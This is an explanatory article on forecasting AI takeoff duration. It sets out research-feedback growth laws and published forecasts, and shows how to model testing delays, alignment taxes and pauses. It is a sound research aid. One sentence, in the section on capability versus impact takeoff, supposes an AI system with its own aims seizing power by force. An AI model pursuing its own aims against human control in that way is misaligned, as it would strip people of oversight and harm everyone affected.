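# Representing safety delays, alignment taxes and triggered pauses in AI takeoff forecasts

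## Takeoff forecasts and the research feedback loop behind them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from speeding up research to far exceeding human ability across most intellectual work. Takeoff forecasts estimate how long this period will last, and published estimates range from a few months to more than a decade. The difference matters because governments, companies and safety researchers would have that long to notice a problem and respond. Most of these forecasts rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors, so each improvement speeds up the search for the next.

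### What the forecast measures

The *takeoff duration* is the time between a stated starting capability and a stated end capability. Forecasters pick different pairs, and two durations are comparable only if the pairs match. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily automate 100%. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he counts a task as readily automatable only if adapting the workflow to AI would be profitable and take less than a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses different milestones, including the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's own forecast depended on which tasks he counted.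 He gave about a 50% chance to a takeoff of under three years when he counted tasks across the world economy, and about 30% when he counted only tasks in AI research and development.

An *arrival date* is the calendar date at which AI reaches some capability. Suppose the capability that marks the start of takeoff arrives on 1 January 2028 and the one that marks its end arrives a year later. A complete six-month halt during 2027 would delay both dates by six months and leave the takeoff duration at one year. The same halt in the middle of 2028 would delay only the later date, extending the duration to eighteen months. The final date would be July 2029 in both cases, so reporting only that date would hide the difference in duration. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, forecasts when AI will automate AI research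 but does not claim to forecast the time from there to superintelligence. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because earlier systems do less to speed up its development.

Davidson also separates *capability takeoff*, the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which its effects on the economy and the world grow. His 20%-to-100% measure tracks capability, because it counts what AI could automate whether or not anyone uses it for that. For impact, he suggests measuring the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year, but warns that economic figures lag behind capabilities and that shortages of buildings and machines can limit output however much thinking AI supplies. In 2023 he guessed that the capability measure would take roughly three years. He guessed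 that actual deployment would take roughly ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided developers manage to make AI do what people intend. He attributed the gap to the usual slow spread of technology, resistance from workers and organisations facing replacement, and caution about handing decisions to machines.

Regulation might keep the economic effect of AI close to zero until a system with its own aims takes power by force, and then the impact would come all at once.

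When safety work is added to a forecast, this distinction determines which curve each rule changes. A regulator who keeps a finished model from customers for three months delays its economic effects, but capability takeoff continues at the same pace if the developer keeps using the model for its own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies first use the relevant systems internally, so this case is the likely one. Everything below concerns capability takeoff.

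### Why AI research by AI feeds on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that full automation of research does not guarantee an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or some other input runs short.

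The loop can run through hardware or software. Better chips require factories and take years to arrive, while improvements in software (training methods, model designs, data and code) can go back into research almost at once. Most recent modelling therefore holds the stock of computing power, or *compute*, constant and lets only the software improve.

AI systems could supply far more research labor than the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (chunks of text) that the computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that takes a researcher about one working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones.

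The loop is already partly closed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the half-year to August. These figures are self-reported, and writing code is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough independent estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They found that progress would accelerate without outside help if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and rising. They stress how uncertain both numbers are, but on this evidence AI has not yet reached the stage described by models in which it does all the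 research.

Easy discoveries tend to come first, which weakens the feedback loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates both effects with a toy model of AI researchers who write papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, progress slows: two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then take four and a half months to write eighteen. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one, each 75% as long as the one before. The pace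 stays constant if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles too.

### The growth law

Economists put the same contest into a formula, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995 on why economies grow. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of compute can do, and let R be *research input*, the labour (human or AI) and compute that go into improving AI. Set both to 1 at the start of takeoff. The growth rate of S, meaning its proportional increase per unit of time, is then

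g = g0 × R^λ × S^(−β)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how far extra research input speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1, they duplicate one another's work or cannot divide it up well. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of S divides the pace of progress by 2^β.

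The ratio r = λ/β is the *research feedback*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. This holds over the long run because the formula implies that S^β grows in line with the accumulated total of R^λ. Permanently doubling R eventually multiplies S^β by 2^λ, and so multiplies S by 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

Now let AI do all the research while compute stays constant. A doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with S, and the law becomes

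g = g0 × S^λ × S^(−β) = g0 × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate is g0 × S^φ, where φ (phi) is λ − β. As S increases, the growth rate rises if φ is positive (r above 1) and falls if φ is negative (r below 1).

When r is below 1, φ is negative, so the growth rate falls as software improves and each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress can still be quick for a while. Forethought calculates that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. When r = 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas, so S grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, φ is positive, so the growth rate rises with S and each doubling takes less time than the last.

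Taken literally, the model has S reach infinity by a definite date if r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before that date. Chan and colleagues likewise note that r must eventually drop below 1 as software nears computational and physical limits. It is unknown how much improvement is possible before then.

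Papers define r differently, so their values may not be comparable. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the exponent on S when the law gives the absolute increase in S instead of the proportional one. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same quantity by adding the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries to the effect of more capable AI on them. This quantity has the same threshold of 1 as λ/β, but away from the threshold the two give different values for the same model.

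A harder question is what S should measure. Counting only efficiency leaves out gains in capability, meaning AI that can do things earlier systems could not. Ord regards an efficiency-only model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could always work on making AI cleverer as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to be less sure, because in its model an explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, with the lower figure setting the limit. If that is right, an efficiency estimate above 1 does not by itself establish that progress will accelerate.

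### A running example

A small example lets us compare safety measures on equal terms. Suppose that AI does all the research from the start of takeoff and that compute stays constant. Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2 and φ = 0.1. Software efficiency, S, initially grows at a rate of one doubling a month, and takeoff ends when S reaches 1,000,000 times its starting value. These values are illustrative, not a forecast of a real takeoff. They keep the arithmetic easy and put r above 1, so that growth accelerates.

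Each time S doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and the harder ideas multiply it by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, for a net factor of 1.07. Growth therefore gets 7% faster with each doubling, and this mild acceleration can build up over about twenty doublings.

The takeoff duration follows from adding up the time that each small improvement takes. In absolute terms S increases at the rate

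dS/dt = g0 × S^(1+φ)

so a small gain dS takes a time of dS / (g0 × S^(1+φ)). Summing these times from 1 up to the end value of S (an integral, for readers who know calculus) gives

T = (1 − S^(−φ)) / (g0 × φ)

One doubling a month is a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or 0.693, per month, so g0 is 8.32 per year. The term S^(−φ) is 1,000,000^(−0.1), or 0.251. So T = 0.749 / 0.832, which is about 0.90 years, or 10.8 months. This is the *baseline forecast*, which excludes all safety effects.

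The first thousandfold improvement takes 7.2 months and the second takes 3.6 months. By the end, software is improving four times as fast as at the start, and the final doubling takes about eight days.

Changing β while leaving the rest alone shows how much depends on which side of the threshold the model falls:

| β | r | φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
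| 0.7 | 0.86 | −0.1 | 7% longer | 43.0 months |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | the same | 19.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 7% shorter | 10.8 months |

(With φ = 0 the formula for T would divide by zero, and the duration is ln S / g0 instead.)

The duration depends on both λ and β, not only on r. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1.0, r is still 1.2, but φ doubles to 0.2 and the takeoff shortens to 6.8 months. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration. Those values would cover the same distance from the same start in 3.7 months. A forecaster should therefore publish both exponents.

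The starting pace has a simpler effect, because T is proportional to the initial doubling time. The running example's one month is in line with Forethought's rough estimate of a month or two once AI has taken over the research. Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace, which would make the running example last four years. The end point matters much less, because progress is so fast by then. Stopping at 100,000 or 10,000,000 instead of 1,000,000 changes T by less than a month.

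The example is least reliable when doublings become short. The formula assumes continuous improvement, but training a leading model can take three months or more, so a doubling every eight days is plausible only if developers can improve systems without long training runs. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. He proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gain on each trip. The example stops well short of infinity, but the same constraint could considerably lengthen its final months. Chan and colleagues list two other frictions that the formula leaves out, a shortage of compute or data for experiments and research tasks that resist automation. Either could make the real figure longer than 10.8 months.

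Safety work can enter this calculation in three ways. A *fixed delay* is a wait of set length, such as two months of testing before each new model goes into use, and adds calendar time however fast progress is. An *alignment tax* is the share of research input or performance that developers give up for safety, which slows growth for as long as they do so. A *triggered pause* is a stop or slowdown that begins when an evaluation or incident meets a stated condition and lasts until developers satisfy the condition for resuming.

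## Finding what a forecast already assumes about safety

Before adding a delay, a tax or a pause, a forecaster needs to know how much of it the baseline forecast already includes. Some forecasters exclude safety pauses, and at least one allows for ordinary testing. Others extrapolate from years in which AI companies were already spending time and money on safety, so their trends include part of that cost, intentionally or not. Anyone who adds it again will overstate the takeoff duration.

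To find what a forecast already assumes about safety, a reader can check the conditions attached to it, look for lags or frictions inside the model, and find out what safety work was going on in the years the data come from. Knowing how the main models work makes all three steps easier.

### How the main forecasts reach their durations

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy) calculates how long takeoff lasts from how much more *effective compute* developers need and how fast they can add it. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson guesses that developers need about 10,000 times as much to get from his 20% milestone to his 100% one, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Human investment alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, so takeoff would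 last about eight years. A more careful simulation, still without help from AI, gives about twelve years. Letting AI take over research tasks along the way cuts this to about five. Across 10,000 runs with varied assumptions, the median is 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took a similar approach in its GATE model (2025). GATE links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, inside a model of the whole economy. Its median settings put human-level AI in 2034. Epoch built it to study automation and economic growth, so it is a weak guide to how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence.

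Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, split takeoff into the gaps between four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a researcher far beyond any human, and superintelligence in every field. Their median estimates of how long human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI help are 4, 19 and 95 years. They then simulated how much AI would shorten those times as its boost to research grew from fivefold to 2,000-fold. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

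Forethought's second paper on the subject, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses the same growth law as the running example. Takeoff begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software then improves about eight times as fast as it did in 2020 to 2024, and r declines as software nears its limits. The estimated chance that takeoff compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year is about 60%, and the chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time is about 20%.

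That result must be converted before it can be compared with a duration. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings at one every three months. The running example completes 24 doublings in 11.7 months, just under Forethought's one-year threshold. Forethought's median values would make it faster. They imply a first doubling in about eleven days and exponents of 0.3 and 0.25, and with them the running example would take 5.4 months from start to finish if r stayed at 1.2 throughout.

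In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 calculation with the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates the automation of coding and then of *research taste* (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), while compute keeps growing. With Eli Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrived within one year of the full automation of coding in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

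The group has updated its forecasts several times since. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything also came forward by about a year and a half, so the gap between the two medians barely changed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began to extrapolate AI's effect on programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue as well. The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came on 10 November. Responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, it forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027.

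### Published estimates of the research feedback

In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, but Davidson counts all spending, while Forethought counts only thinking labour and holds the compute for experiments constant.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* derives Forethought's figure through a chain of adjustments, none of which concerns safety work. It starts from Epoch's data on computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Better training also makes AI more capable, so Forethought doubles the figure to 2.8. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to about 4. A fixed supply of compute for experiments lowers it to about 3. It falls to about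 1.7 because researchers would also stop getting larger machines for which nobody has yet designed algorithms. Finally, Forethought lowers it to 1.2 because it expects easy discoveries to run out before takeoff begins. Since every step is uncertain, Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance of initial acceleration at about 60%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used an r in the AI 2027 supplement, but inferred it from their own guess about the first gap. In their median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The later AI Futures Model has no single r. Its nearest equivalent is whether doublings would get faster through better research taste alone, with compute held constant. On that test, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, and doublings get faster in 38% of runs. The group's central case therefore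 no longer accelerates, but the model still allows for fast takeoffs because compute grows and coding improves too.

| Model | Start and end of takeoff | Headline result | Research feedback | Treatment of safety and lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks; AI could automate 100% | Median 2.9 years in simulation; 3 years in Davidson's own judgement | 1.25 | No deployment lag in the simulation; ordinary testing in his own judgement |
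| AI 2027 supplement (2025) | Superhuman coder; superintelligence | About 1 year | Inferred from the first gap; doublings get shorter | Conditions cover the start date and compute only |
| Forethought simulation (2025) | Full automation of AI research; a chosen amount of progress | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in under 1 year | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | No pauses for safety, understanding or legal review |
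| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Full automation of coding; superintelligence | 43% chance of under 3 years, with Lifland's settings | No single value; median doublings get longer | Since August 2026, as fast as technically feasible |

### Read the conditions

A *conditional* forecast describes what happens if a stated assumption holds. An *unconditional* forecast averages over everything that might happen, including a pause by companies or governments. A forecaster can add a slowdown to a forecast that assumes none, but adding one to an unconditional forecast would partly double count it, because that forecast already gives a slowdown some weight.

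Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that superhuman AI researchers arrive by a certain date if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 40% chance of a slowdown. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A reader who mistakes the 34% for the no-slowdown figure and applies the same adjustment counts the chance of a slowdown twice and gets 0.6 × 34% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 24%.

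A forecast's conditions can easily get lost between versions. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson says that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take less than a year "unless we purposefully slow down". In the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he gives the same forecast without that qualification, so a reader of the slides could mistake it for an unconditional prediction.

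The AI Futures Project's supplementary documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. In August 2026 the forecasters admitted that they had not thought much about the question and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. All their forecasts from then on assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Because the earlier forecasts rest on inconsistent assumptions, a forecaster who wants to add safety effects should start from the August 2026 edition or a later one.

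The November forecast has a slightly looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A year-long halt would break it, but a few extra weeks of testing might not, so it is less clear how much safety work the forecast leaves out. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments limited progress, which suggests that his figure also assumes no such limit. If so, he and the AI Futures Project disagree about the technology rather than about whether anyone will slow down.

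A forecast's assumptions about safety can matter more than everything else in the model. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Forethought states its condition most precisely. Its scenario has no pauses for people to understand what is happening, make sure that development is safe or assess legal risk, so a forecaster can add the full length of any such pause to Forethought's result. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow, but these conditions don't specify how much testing takes place along the way. Their scenario can't replace their forecast, because in the scenario's racing ending superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the median in their supplement.

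### Look for lags and frictions

A model can contain delays that do not appear in its headline. Readers can look for them in the parameter list, the limitations section and any adjustments the forecaster made by hand after running the model.

Davidson's work shows why the hand adjustments matter. His simulation gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years, and his slides list "Assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI" as one of its limitations. He then adjusted the results by judgement. He made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for lags in putting AI to work on research, moving staff to new tasks and gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, because AI might improve in a sudden jump. The adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which is 3 years in his personal estimate, but they moved the 10th percentile from 0.8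 to 0.3 years and the 90th from 12.5 to 20 years.

Davidson says his personal median of 3 years already includes standard testing and gradual release, but not an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding a system back for more than six months. A forecaster who starts from 3 years should therefore add only delays beyond ordinary testing, while one who starts from the 2.9-year median can add ordinary testing too.

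Other frictions are unrelated to safety. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive for investors to expand spending quickly. The August edition of the AI Futures Model simulates the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Forethought ran a variant of its model with the same feature and reached the same broad conclusion. These frictions don't replace a safety delay, because a company still has to test a model after training it.

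Broad allowances for unknown problems are harder to classify. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project expects real research to contain bottlenecks that the model misses, because some steps have to happen one after another. In his version, each simulated run has a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff duration of six months. If a run would otherwise last two months, the minimum adds four. A month of mandatory testing might be one of the steps Halstead had in mind, in which case it fits within those four months and doesn't lengthen the run. If he meant only technical steps, the month should be added to the six. The forecaster has to choose one of these readings and should state which.

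### Ask what safety work shaped the data

In recent years, companies were already testing models, training them to follow instructions and checking their output. A forecaster who extrapolates trends from those years assumes that this work will continue, even if they never mention safety.

The AI Futures Project's new method, for example, measures *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolates the gain above 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 and that the gain doubles every five months, and he expects full automation of coding at an uplift of about 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Halstead points out that unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment have already held uplift down, so the trend should already reflect them. The current uplift of 2 already includes the time engineers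 lose to checking what an AI writes, so a forecaster who subtracts checking time from the extrapolated uplift counts it twice.

Halstead also explains why the trend might not hold. If AI's technical skill improves faster than its reliability, and companies need both, alignment could become the bottleneck and slow the growth in uplift. The historical trend already includes the safety burden of its period, so it remains a good guide only while that burden grows in step with everything else. If the burden grows faster, a forecast can legitimately add the excess.

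The same applies when forecasters correct an old scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%. Both percentages compare the scenario with what companies achieved, so the correction already includes any time those companies spent on safety in 2025.

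If companies always devoted the same share of their research input to safety, each doubling of total input also doubled the input to capabilities. The safety work in the data then lowers the starting pace but doesn't bias the estimate of r.

A rising safety share also distorts r. If the number of researchers doubles while the share working on safety goes from 5% to 15%, the number working on capabilities grows by a factor of 2 × 0.85 / 0.95, or 1.79, which is 0.84 doublings. If software efficiency doubled 1.2 times over the same period, counting all researchers gives an r of 1.2, while counting only capabilities researchers gives 1.43. Applying a separate safety tax to the lower figure would count the slowdown from safety work twice.

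### Correcting for double counting

The correction is to add only the difference between the new safety burden and the old one. Let s_old be the share of research input that went to safety while the data accumulated, and s_new the share in the scenario under study. If safety work simply takes input away from capabilities research, the starting pace changes by the factor

((1 − s_new) / (1 − s_old))^λ

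Suppose the starting pace in the running example comes from a period in which companies spent 10% of their research input on safety, and the forecaster wants to know what would happen at 20%. With λ = 0.6, the factor is (0.8 / 0.9)^0.6, or 0.93, and the takeoff duration rises from 10.8 months to 11.6. A forecaster who overlooks the original 10% uses 0.8^0.6, or 0.87, and gets 12.4 months, which nearly doubles the estimated effect of the safety work. If the share stays at 10% in the scenario, the forecaster should add nothing, but the same mistake would add 0.7 months.

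The formula needs a value for s_old, and a range is better than an uncheckable guess. If the forecaster has no evidence about s_old, setting it to zero gives an upper bound on the added time, provided that the share is rising.

Extrapolation can also count too little safety work, because the growth law shortens every step by the same proportion. Suppose that testing took three days of each month in the historical data, and that developers could not use a new model until testing was over. At the start of the running example, a doubling takes a month, so the trend leaves room for those three days. By the end, a doubling takes about eight days, and the same proportion leaves less than one day for testing. That is reasonable if AI speeds up testing as much as research. If the tests still take three days, the forecast is more than two days too short for each doubling at that stage, and the forecaster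 has to add the missing time as a fixed delay.

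## Adding a fixed delay for testing and deployment

A three-month wait can lengthen a forecast takeoff by three months, by much more, or not at all. It adds nothing if the developer has to hold a new model back from customers but can still use it for research. If the developer also has to keep the model out of its own research, progress slows or stops until the wait ends. If the rule covers every new model, the wait recurs in each cycle of the feedback loop.

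### A wait before public release

Suppose testing delays each model's public release by three months, but the developer uses the model in its own research immediately. The running example still takes 10.8 months, but the gap between the developer and the public grows during takeoff. Three months in, the developer's software is about 10 times as efficient as at the start, while the public still has the starting version. When the developer reaches 1,000,000, the public has the version from three months earlier, at about 2,400, a gap of more than 400-fold.

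Developers use unreleased models this way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged work they do, including AI research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected public deployment.

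One of those interviewees described a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper models for sale. Testing before release would then apply to the cheaper models, and the large model doing the research might never go through it.

### One wait before internal use

Suppose the developer must test a finished model for three months before using it for research, and does no other research in that time. From the moment the wait begins, the rest of the curve keeps its shape but shifts three months to the right, so the running example takes 13.8 months. The timing of the wait doesn't affect this total, because software efficiency is the same when research resumes as when it stopped.

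The forecaster has to say when takeoff starts. If it starts when the first model that does all the research is deployed, three months of testing before then leave the duration at 10.8 months. The duration is 13.8 months if takeoff starts when that model is finished, or if the three-month delay comes after the model is deployed.

A complete stop is also the most expensive version of this wait, since the developer could go on using the model it already has. Suppose the wait comes at the start, the AI workforce runs on the old software for three months, and everything it discovers becomes usable when the wait ends. New ideas still get harder to find, so the growth law with a frozen workforce is

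g = g0 × S^(−β)

Software efficiency then rises 4.2-fold in the three months instead of 10.3-fold. Once the workforce switches to the new software, the takeoff is 1.1 months behind the baseline, so it lasts 11.9 months. Treating the test as a full stop would overstate the delay almost threefold.

### A wait before every new model

Suppose that, instead of running a single test, the developer has to stop for a month each time software efficiency grows tenfold, because each tenfold gain brings a new model that needs testing before research can use it. Growing from 1 to 1,000,000 takes six tenfold gains, so the rule adds six months and the takeoff lasts 16.8 months. This includes a month for testing the final model. If the forecaster counts the takeoff as over when that model is finished rather than when it passes its test, there are only five pauses and the takeoff lasts 15.8 months.

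The first tenfold gain takes 3.0 months in the baseline and 4.0 with the wait, a third longer. The last takes 0.9 months in the baseline and 1.9 with the wait, more than twice as long. The wait therefore causes the largest proportional slowdown when progress is fastest.

Because the waits have a set length, they also matter more in forecasts that were already fast. If the first doubling took half a month instead of a month, the baseline would fall to 5.4 months, but the rule would still add six and more than double the total. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes a possible case in which the first doubling after full automation takes less than a day. A month of testing per model would then make up nearly the whole takeoff. (An alignment tax behaves differently, since it stretches every step by a proportion.)

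The result also depends on how often the rule applies. A one-month wait adds three months if it applies at every hundredfold gain, and about twenty if it applies at every doubling. A forecaster who assumes "one month of testing per model" therefore also needs to specify how far apart the models are. The rule can also change that spacing. A developer facing a wait per model has a reason to build fewer models with larger jumps between them, which would reduce the delay and make each test cover a bigger change.

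### When research continues on the previous model

The rule above stops research during each test. In practice a developer would probably keep its approved models working while it tests the next one. If improvements arrive continuously and each has to wait for a time L before research can use it, then at any moment the workforce runs on the software of L months ago. The difficulty of new ideas still depends on the newest software, because that is what researchers are trying to improve. The growth rate becomes

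g = g0 × S(t)^(−β) × S(t − L)^λ

where S(t) is software efficiency now and S(t − L) is its value L months earlier. To simulate this, a forecaster stores the past values of S and looks up the right one at each step. The lookup needs values from before takeoff as well. The figures below assume that S was 1 throughout that period. If software was already improving, the early values would be lower than 1 and the takeoff slightly longer.

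With a lag of one month, the running example takes 17.0 months. Research never stops, yet the takeoff is slightly longer than with six one-month stops:

| Gain in software efficiency | Baseline (months) | One-month stop at each tenfold gain | One-month lag, research continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 to 100 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
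| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | 10.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |

(The stages are rounded, so they may not add exactly to the totals.)

The lag slows progress a lot because it applies to every improvement, whereas the stops happen only six times. Its effect also grows as progress speeds up. By the end of the example, the newest software is about 3.5 times as efficient as the approved software that the workforce runs on.

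| Lag before research use | Takeoff duration (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| One week | 12.5 |
| One month | 17.0 |
| Three months | 25.6 |
| Six months | 35.6 |

For lags much shorter than a doubling, the added time is roughly L × λ × ln(final S), which in this example is 8.3 times the lag. For longer lags, the formula overstates the added time, which is actually 6.2 times the lag at one month and 4.1 times at six months.

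Each extra month of lag therefore adds less to the forecast if the model already has a lag. Going from no lag to one month adds 6.2 months, while going from three months to six adds 10.0, or about 3.3 per month of lag. So a month of testing adds less to a forecast that already simulates three-month training runs than to one that treats every improvement as instantly usable. Testing adds even less if it overlaps with training, because only the part that extends beyond training belongs in L.

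This term fits naturally into some existing models. The Full Takeoff Model, for instance, lets software improvements spread across all computers immediately but includes an optional lag between designing new chips and starting to manufacture them. A testing delay would add the same kind of lag before software improvements spread.

### Why a fixed lag rules out an explosion

The formula for the running example reaches infinity after 14.4 months without a lag, but any fixed lag, however short, keeps it finite at all times. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that the same lagged equation stays finite in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, and the argument needs only one substitution.

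Let B = S^β, which in the running example is the square root of S. The lagged equation then turns into

dB/dt = β × g0 × S(t − L)^λ

How fast B grows depends only on what S was L months ago. The current value of S drops out of the right-hand side because a higher S makes each percentage gain larger in absolute terms but also makes new ideas harder to find, and these two effects cancel in terms of B.

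If L is one month, the workforce spends the first month running on software from before takeoff, so S(t − L) is 1 throughout. B therefore rises at a constant 0.347 a month, from 1 to 1.35, and S reaches 1.81. During the second month, the workforce runs on software from the first month, whose efficiency rises from 1 to 1.81. The growth rate of B therefore increases from 0.347 to 0.495 a month, and by the end of the month B is 1.77 and S is 3.12. Each later month depends on the previous one in the same way.

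In each interval of length L, S starts at a finite value and grows at a rate set by its values in the previous interval, which were all finite. S stays finite throughout, so the next interval also starts at a finite value. A shorter lag means more intervals, but the number before any date is still finite. A lag of one day, for example, divides the 14.4 months into about 440 intervals. S therefore cannot reach infinity on any date.

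Li and colleagues also show that a fixed lag prevents an explosion when progress happens through separate improvements at random times instead of continuously.

Growth without an explosion can still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues show that if r is above 1, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually grows by a factor of r in every interval of length L. With a three-month lag and Chan and colleagues' central estimates of the exponents, which Li and colleagues use only as an illustration, the logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had already improved a millionfold would reach a trillionfold improvement 6.4 months later, and a trillion-trillionfold improvement 6.4 months after that. Anyone using the result to argue that testing makes takeoff safe would have to account for growth this fast.

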